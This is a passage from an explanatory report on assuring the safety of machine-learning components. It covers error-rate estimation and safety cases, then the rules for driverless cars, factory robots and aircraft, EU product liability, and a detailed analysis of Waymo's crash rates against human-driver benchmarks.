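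After deployment, the developers monitor both the component and the assumptions behind its requirements. If the warehouse moves its racks and people walk into the cart's path ten times an hour instead of twice, collisions will increase fivefold even if the detector is as good as before. Use can also reveal new hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly recognised cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, and its discovery led the developers to revise the hazard analysis.

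### How a probability enters the argument

The cart's limit of one miss in 2,000 encounters needs an estimate to compare it with. If some kinds of encounter are harder than others, the developers can estimate the miss rate for each kind and weight it by how often that kind occurs:

λ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of encounters of kind i, eᵢ is the probability of a miss in such an encounter, and λ is the overall probability of a miss.

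| Person in the cart's path | Share of encounters | Chance of a miss | Contribution to λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright, in full view | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| Kneeling or bending | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00009 |
| Half hidden | 1% | 1 in 50 | 0.00020 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.00038 |

The total miss rate is about one in 2,600 encounters, which is within the limit. More than half of the misses come from the rarest kind of encounter, those with half-hidden people. If these made up 2% of encounters instead of 1%, the miss rate would rise to about one in 1,700 and the detector would no longer meet the limit.

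Dong and colleagues apply the same sum to thousands of tiny regions, or cells, of a network's possible inputs. They first work backwards from accidents to find the error rate the machine can tolerate. Engineers go through the data that pass between components and ask what would happen if each item were missing, late or wrong. They then draw a fault tree to show which combinations of component failures lead to an accident, and use it to divide the tolerable risk among the components. The cart's calculation is a very small fault tree, in which a collision requires both the camera and the scanner to miss someone.

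The method estimates each cell's error rate by testing random inputs, and calculates the cell's weight from existing data. Dong and colleagues tried it on three artificial data sets in which each input is a point on a square. The first came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and they divided its square into 62,500 cells.

| Data set | Error rate on test points | Average error rate over all cells | Error rate weighted by use |
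| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

For the Siemens data, the plain average understates the network's error rate in use. The weighted rate is higher because the network makes most of its errors in a part of the square where inputs often fall.

The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying. The method assumes that the data reflect real use. If the test points do too, their error rate should be close to the weighted rate, but with sparse data it is almost ten times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to networks that are robust to small changes in the input. Another likely cause is how the method treats cells without data. Nobody knows the right answer there, so the method takes the network's most common answer as correct. A network that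 is wrong throughout such a cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation.

The calculated uncertainty does not reflect this problem. For the Siemens data, the method's upper limit for the weighted error rate is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That margin covers random variation in the calculation, but not the chance that an assumption is wrong.

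The method also assumes that each cell has only one right answer and that inputs are spread evenly within it. The network must do better than guessing in every cell, and the errors in the estimates for different cells must be independent. Successive inputs must be independent too, so for the cart an input should be a whole encounter rather than a single image.

There are too many possible photographs to divide into cells this way. Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, use these to estimate how common each kind of image is, and test a sample of cells. Their method also assumes that the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty.

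Dong and colleagues used this version on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. On each, they compared ordinary training with training on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Training on the altered images lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate. On the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall. Comparing networks in this way is useful even if the absolute error rates are uncertain.

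The underwater study also lacked a numerical safety target. The goal was for the robot to be as safe as human divers and remote operators, but there may be too few records of how often people cause accidents in this work. A safety case needs the human accident rate as much as the network's error rate, and improving the network would not provide it.

### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies concluded in a 2025 report that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that the two communities have little contact. The committee wrote that machine-learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, and that companies have already put systems on public roads and elsewhere without making sure they are safe.

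Safety engineers set a separate limit for each hazard, but training mainly improves average performance. The National Academies suggest that developers list the situations the machine will face, set an accuracy target for each, and collect enough data to reach it. The cart would have a separate target for passing a kneeling worker, so thousands of easy encounters with people standing in full view could not offset failures in that situation.

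The committee also wants networks to output how uncertain they are, in a form that other parts of the machine can rely on. If a network assigns a 99% probability to a pedestrian going next to one of a set of places, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, pedestrians will go somewhere else ten times as often as the designers of a cart that plans around those places expected.

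Several teams could also write the requirements separately and compare them, since agreement would suggest that the requirements are sound. Developers should change the backgrounds of test images to find out whether a network relies on them. Because new objects will keep appearing in an open environment, developers also need a permanent process for collecting examples of them and retraining the network.

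AMLAS covers some of this, including separate verification and data requirements tied to hazards. But it does not let developers check before deployment whether the training data vary in every way that will matter. Paterson and colleagues list related open questions: how to set precise safety measures for learned components, justify the choice of data, and monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

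### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson argues that engineers should look for ways the machine could be unsafe.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

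Independent review is the usual remedy for bias, because a separate team has less reason to defend the design. In the SMIRK project, reviewers inspected the requirements individually before they met to compare findings. But an independent adviser approved the Nimrod's safety case despite its gaps. Review works only if the reviewers have the time, knowledge and authority to reject the case.

Developers can also list reasons their argument might be wrong, as in the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. For the cart, one reason might be that dust on the lenses makes both the camera and the scanner fail. The developers would then have to test both sensors with dusty lenses or schedule cleaning. Listing such reasons counters confirmation bias because it makes finding problems part of the job. It helps less with hazards that nobody on the team can imagine.

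The objection that nobody can write a complete specification for an open environment is harder to answer, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge it. When a machine takes over perception and decisions from a person, much of what the person understood without instructions is left out of the written requirements. A driver knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, but there is nothing about balls in the requirements for a pedestrian detector. Developers can narrow the operating domain, which works better for a warehouse than for a city, and they can monitor the machine in use.

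Monitoring can be very informative when another sensor detects the component's errors. If 100 carts work 16 hours a day, they have 3,200 encounters a day, and a detector at its miss-rate limit misses an average of 1.6 people a day. The scanner would catch nearly all of these misses and could record each one. If the miss rate doubled, there would be about 32 misses in ten days instead of 16, enough to prompt an investigation. Without a backup sensor, the first sign of such a change might be an injury.

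Outsiders can rarely judge how well companies do any of this. Aurora, the driverless-truck company, has published the framework of its safety case. The main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it, roughly that the vehicles drive well, handle faults safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. The framework is broader than AMLAS because it covers the whole vehicle and the company's management. However, Aurora has not published the full evidence, so readers can see what it thinks it must prove but cannot check whether it has. The SMIRK team published its evidence along with its argument, but its car exists only in a simulator, and the team warns against ever using the system in a real vehicle.

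## Rules for vehicles, factory robots and aircraft

Whether a company has to show its safety case to an outsider depends on the product and where it is sold. In Europe and Japan, an authority has to approve a car's driving system before it goes on sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Makers of factory robots also mostly assess their own products, but from January 2027 EU law will require an independent check of some safety functions that use machine learning. Aviation authorities approve every large aircraft design in advance, and their guidance so far covers only machine-learning components whose training has ended.

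| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving, where authorities approve vehicles before sale | Draft law, past the UN vote but not in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Automated driving, in a wider group of countries | Template for national laws |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Voluntary standard |
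| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Draft of a voluntary standard |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| European and US papers on machine learning in aviation | Aircraft and related systems | Guidance and proposals |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | Law, with a cut-off date of 9 December 2026 |

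### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Because countries belong to different treaties, the forum passed two texts with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

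The UN Regulation voted on in June will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The treaty gives governments six months to object, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) started that period on 30 July. UN News had expected the regulation to take about a month to come into force.

The central requirement is that the system pose no unreasonable risk and drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". If a child runs into the road 12 metres ahead of a robotaxi doing 25 miles per hour, even a competent driver in its place would hit the child, because a person who takes three-quarters of a second to react needs about 17 metres to stop from that speed on a dry road. But a careful driver who had noticed children playing might already have slowed to 15 miles per hour, and would stop in about 8 metres. Whether the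 robotaxi meets the standard depends on how much caution people expect before the child appears, which the rules do not quantify.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures and assigned responsibilities for safety from the first design until the last car is retired. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that internal and external auditors must check this system periodically. They examine the company more than the car. For example, an auditor might check whether a test driver's report that the car failed to detect a cyclist reaches someone who can delay a release.

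For each driving feature, the manufacturer then writes a safety case, as described in the previous section, and an authority reviews it. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Because simulators can be wrong, the manufacturer must show that its simulator is accurate enough for each use and state its limits.

The authority can run its own tests, but these will reveal only common faults. Passing 59 randomly chosen tests in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that a car fails fewer than one in 20 such tests. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the manufacturer's evidence and from reviewers who know enough to find its weaknesses.

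After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars. It must promptly notify the authorities of critical events, send a follow-up report soon afterwards, and periodically report on wider trends. Each car stores data about its automated driving for investigators.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, thinks the draft's reporting thresholds are too low. The draft would require a report when an injury needs medical attention, which the group says could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It would also require one when a car needs a tow, although minor sensor damage can be enough to immobilise an automated car. These complaints about paperwork are reasonable, but reporting minor crashes also reveals problems sooner, since serious crashes are rare.

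Remote assistance is among the subjects that the first versions of the rules do not address, according to a list of future work described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Having too few remote agents stopped Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, yet a manufacturer could get approval without meeting any specific requirement on how many it needs. A reviewer could still raise the question under the general ban on unreasonable risk.

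Manufacturers will also have to start without final guidance on what the requirements mean. The forum may adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

### Why there is no numerical pass mark

The rules set no maximum crash rate. Japan's representative said when presenting them in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

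A single crash-rate limit would be hard to set because the rules cover everything from motorway driving to robotaxis in city centres. It would also be impractical to check before sale, because vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. Minor crash rates can be measured sooner, but they are an unreliable guide to death rates.

Even the draft guidance avoids numbers. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission proposal on tests of how cars and their users respond when the system can't continue. The proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and instead encouraged manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios.

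Carmakers and consumer advocates both object to this vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the rules but argues that nobody can measure a "competent and careful" driver, and that covering every "reasonably foreseeable" situation would require an endless list of tests. It would prefer measurable criteria for specific scenarios and, until these exist, wants regulators to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. But that standard is no easier to measure than careful driving, and it gives crash investigators less guidance.

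The group also objects to the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no driver can rule out every collision caused by a hidden obstacle or a blocked sensor. Draft guidance softens this requirement for crashes during testing. The manufacturer must find the cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it has fixed the problem.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, agrees that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria, but it worries more about who checks the result. It warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This seems the more serious problem, because a precise standard does little if only the manufacturer sees the evidence, and a well-informed reviewer can reject a weak argument even under a vague one. However, the Alliance for Automotive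 Innovation claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules envisage.

### Self-certification in the United States

No federal authority in the United States approves a new car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls later. The law requires these standards to be objective, and they cover things like brakes and lights but not how well software drives. A company can therefore fit its driving system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and put it on the road without any federal assessment of how the system drives. States can impose their own conditions, such as the permits California requires.

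A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals usually needs an exemption from federal safety standards, because many of them assume a human driver. A manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a faster process, in which each exemption comes with operating terms that the agency can tighten or relax as the driving system changes. As a result, the same software gets more federal scrutiny in a vehicle without a steering wheel than in one with an unused steering wheel.

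NHTSA is also rewriting standards so that fewer vehicles need exemptions. It has studied how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the requirement for manual brake controls in automated vehicles but keep the same stopping distances. At the same time, the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme under which it would have reviewed automated vehicles more closely.

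NHTSA said in its notice of 31 July 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, but it had not proposed any. A bill introduced in February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace much of the state regulation. Sidley expects the UN text to influence American regulators but thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy it into law.

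The UN's review before deployment would not fit the current US system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff for such reviews, and that long reviews would delay cars that could save lives. The Alliance would let the agency audit documents instead. The AAMVA (2026), an association of the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wants approval before deployment, independent review of each safety case and a public summary.

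When a driving system does not need approval in advance, the first outside evidence about it comes from its use on public roads. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but Consumer Reports points out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. A count of 20 crashes is the same whether the vehicles drove one million miles or 50 million.

Approval in advance can be slow and restrictive too. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, with requirements much like the UN's. But under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law. Waymo had twice that many vehicles in its fleet in early 2026.

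### Factory robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition replaced one from 2011. Part 1 is for companies that build robots, and part 2 is for those that install them. Installation has its own part because much of the danger depends on how a robot is set up. For example, an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can cause serious injuries with a blade.

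The new edition is more explicit about how reliable each safety function must be, and it adds cybersecurity requirements. It also incorporates a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, which limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, for example 140 newtons on a hand and 65 on the face. An installer can measure these forces with a sensor, whatever software moves the arm. A robot with an unreliable learned policy can therefore meet the standard if conventional controls limit its speed and force or keep it away from people.

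ISO 10218 is voluntary, although customers often demand it. It can carry legal weight in the EU, where authorities presume a machine complies if it follows a standard listed for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no regulation specifically for robots and relies on general rules, including every employer's duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards.

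The EU Machinery Regulation is law and replaces a 2006 directive. Most manufacturers can still assess their own machines under it. The exceptions include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For these, an independent body must examine the design, check the individual machine or approve the manufacturer's quality system.

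How this rule applies depends on what the learned component does. If a learned policy moves an arm and an ordinary laser scanner stops it when someone comes near, the policy does not perform the safety function, so the manufacturer can assess the robot itself. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network, the network performs the safety function and may need an outside assessment. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to use the simple monitors that engineers already prefer.

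It is unclear which components need outside assessment because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only components that keep learning after sale, or any component whose behaviour came from training. Under the narrower reading, a network that detects people and never changes after leaving the factory would not need outside assessment, even though its errors could injure someone just as easily.

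Other requirements are clearer. A machine that learns or acts autonomously must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its risk assessment must consider how its behaviour is meant to change after sale. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the records are kept for a year. These records should help investigators work out why a robot failed to stop.

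### Robots that have to balance

The usual rules for emergency stops are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. Pressing the red button must either cut the power at once or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. Some machines can halt with their motors still powered, but this does not count as an emergency stop because a fault could make them move again.

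If an emergency stop cuts a humanoid's power at once, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Leaving the power on keeps the robot upright, but a faulty robot could then keep moving its arms. The best choice under the existing rules is to have the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. This takes a few seconds, during which the emergency stop depends on the robot's balance control. The robot may still fall if a fault in that control prompted the stop.

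If a neural network controls the robot's balance, the manufacturer has to show that the network is reliable enough for an emergency stop, and in the EU it may also need an outside assessment. An engineer could avoid this by designing legs that lock mechanically or a body that folds down safely without power, but the robot would be heavier and less agile.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to specify how such robots should stop. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including those that balance on wheels as well as those with legs. The standard was at an early drafting stage in 2025, and new ISO standards often take about three years, so it is unlikely to be finished before 2027 or 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to justify their own solutions. The simplest is to keep people out of the robot's area, but this gives up much of the benefit of a robot designed to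 work in places built for people.

### Aircraft

An aviation authority must approve the design of a new type of large aircraft, including its software, before an airline can fly it. The usual process relies on tracing the software to written requirements, which does not work for a trained neural network. Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) yet has a complete alternative for learned components.

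EASA has described what it might accept in more detail than the FAA has. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that act without human oversight. Developers have to define the component's operating domain, justify the training data, show that the network performs well on new data, and give users enough information to judge its output. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles and planned work, but no requirements a manufacturer could meet to gain approval.

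The easiest components to approve are therefore those whose errors matter little, or whose errors the pilot or another system can catch. A network might point out a runway to a pilot who can also see it. A simple monitor could take over if a network's commands would bring the aircraft too close to the ground. A network that could cause a crash by itself would have to meet the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which no practical test can demonstrate.

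Small drones are an exception because authorities mostly regulate where and how people fly them. In the EU and the United States, many drones under 25 kilograms need no design approval for ordinary flights within the pilot's sight. Their makers can use neural networks for obstacle avoidance without proving a failure rate, since the rules reduce the danger by limiting height and restricting flights over people.

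EASA's guidance excludes components that keep learning in service, and the FAA's roadmap treats them separately from components whose training has ended. An approval applies to a particular design, and if a network changes its parameters after testing, the aircraft is flying with untested software. Learning from a new situation could also make the network perform worse in a familiar one.

Continued learning would also make the service record much less useful. If 200 aircraft with the same fixed network each fly 3,000 hours a year without a failure, their 600,000 hours show with 95% confidence that the network fails less than once in 200,000 hours under those conditions. If each aircraft's network learns separately, the fleet has 200 different networks with only 3,000 hours each. Each record then supports a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours, and only if the network did not change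 during the year.

Manufacturers can still collect flight recordings and use them to retrain the network on the ground, then test the new version and apply for approval of the change. This takes longer than learning in flight, but every aircraft then receives the same tested version.

### Who pays when an approved machine causes harm

A manufacturer can be liable for injuries even if its product was approved. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software, so a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi could have a claim against the developer of its driving system as well as the carmaker. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

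The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs products sold earlier, so two similar robots in the same factory may fall under different rules for years.

Several provisions matter especially for learned components. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a software update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale.

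Proving a defect in a neural network could be nearly impossible for an injured person, so courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Finally, the court presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the injury, which gives manufacturers another reason to comply with the Machinery Regulation.

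In many member states, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may try this defence when a network fails in a rare situation. It will be hard to use if the company knew such situations existed but had too few examples of them. Courts have yet to decide how the defence applies to learned components.

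The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a company's lost production. If a robot stops a car plant for an hour without hurting anyone, the plant's owner can recover the loss only under its contract with the supplier or other laws.

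## The safety record of driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis have the largest public safety record of any machine that depends on learned components. Through June 2026 they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers on the same streets. An independent study by an American insurers' institute also found fewer crashes. The mileage is still too small to show that the cars are involved in fewer deaths, and crash rates leave out some of the cars' worst behaviour, such as driving past stopped school buses.

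### Waymo's crash rates

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Waymo divides the number of crashes it has reported by the miles it has driven and publishes the rates online, next to a benchmark for human drivers. The crash counts below are calculated from the published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
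| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Waymo's cars have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 90 million miles, compared with once every 4.7 million for human drivers. The uncertainty intervals, calculated here from the counts, reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. They don't include error in the human benchmark, which is probably larger.

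The three serious crashes may be an undercount, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that records a serious injury or death. In 2025, a motorcyclist died in a crash with a Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in nearby Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's figures for the Phoenix area imply only one serious crash, so at least one of these two is missing. But even ten more serious crashes would leave Waymo 78% below the benchmark.

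The totals cover every version of the software since 2020, and newer versions seem to be safer. An older example on Waymo's page gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. There were about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. That drop is too large to be due to chance, although changes in where the cars drive could explain part of it.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

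The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own cars have driven too little for a comparison. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles.

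The benchmark for Waymo's crash rate is the number of vehicles that crash per million miles, because Waymo counts only its own cars. US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles, so 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

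Waymo also corrects its human benchmark for crashes that people don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark from about 2.6 to 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any that human drivers fail to report make its reductions in those crashes look smaller.

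The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, they average 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with the 5.2 that human drivers would average with that mix. Waymo does the same calculation with many small areas.

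Nobody has the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If the difference is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

The comparison also favours Waymo because the benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful one. Goodall's "model" driver has a third fewer crashes than average. If the same is true of injury crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate is about 73% lower than that driver's.

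Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the insurers' study, 15 of 33 crashes of occupied Waymo cars may have injured someone, compared with 6 of 31 crashes of empty ones. If both groups had the occupied cars' rate, the total number of possible injury crashes would have been about 38% higher. The same adjustment would lower the reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's latest figures from 82% to about 75%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

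The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, so the percentage reductions depend mainly on the human benchmark. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected if humans had driven all those miles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%.

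### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's cars avoid crashes at intersections far better than they avoid being in rear-end crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
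| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but would make up only a sixth of those of human drivers. Their share is larger because other types of crash fell even more, not because Waymo has more rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report to NHTSA, points out that a type whose rate falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of crashes. Conversely, a type whose rate falls by less becomes a larger share.

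In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the insurers' study, the Waymo car was the one hit from behind. A car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over the driver behind. The study found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, but the 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

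Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with the 13 predicted by the benchmark. The difference is not statistically significant, so the data don't show that Waymo is better at avoiding these severe crashes.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used police records without correcting for unreported crashes. Instead, they read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police.

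The study started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing the many duplicates, along with reports of events such as a parking-gate arm touching a car, left 736 crashes. Of these, 159 were judged serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report. Waymo's cars were driving without a human driver in 64 of the 159.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

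The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, however slight, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the police-reported rate for human drivers. If only the 25 crashes that the researchers were confident a person would report are counted, the rate is 88% below the human one. The researchers also included the 39 doubtful cases in their result to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate. The comparison using all 372 crashes is clearly unfair because people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper, so a raw count of robotaxi crashes can mislead.

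Results also varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury-crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

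The study was also too small to show how well the cars avoid crashes with cyclists. It found three, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's newer and much larger data set shows a clear reduction in these crashes compared with human drivers.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study relies on Waymo for the miles driven and the descriptions of crashes. The agreement between the two analyses is therefore stronger evidence for the benchmark than for the underlying data. However, companies have a strong reason to report injury crashes, because NHTSA can penalise them for leaving any out.

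### Why the two analyses disagree about San Francisco

In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in all crashes worth reporting to the police. The 90% reduction that Waymo reports is for injury crashes, so the two figures measure different things.

| San Francisco | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
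| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Once both analyses count injury crashes, most of the gap disappears. The 35% may be too low because police around San Francisco seem to record few minor crashes, which would understate the human crash rate. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crash records there, compared with 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. The Waymo count, however, includes every crash that a reasonable person would have reported, whether or not local police would have recorded it.

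The human injury rates in the last two rows still differ by a factor of five. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, but at that time Waymo drove almost entirely in San Francisco, where streets are crowded and crashes are more frequent. Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

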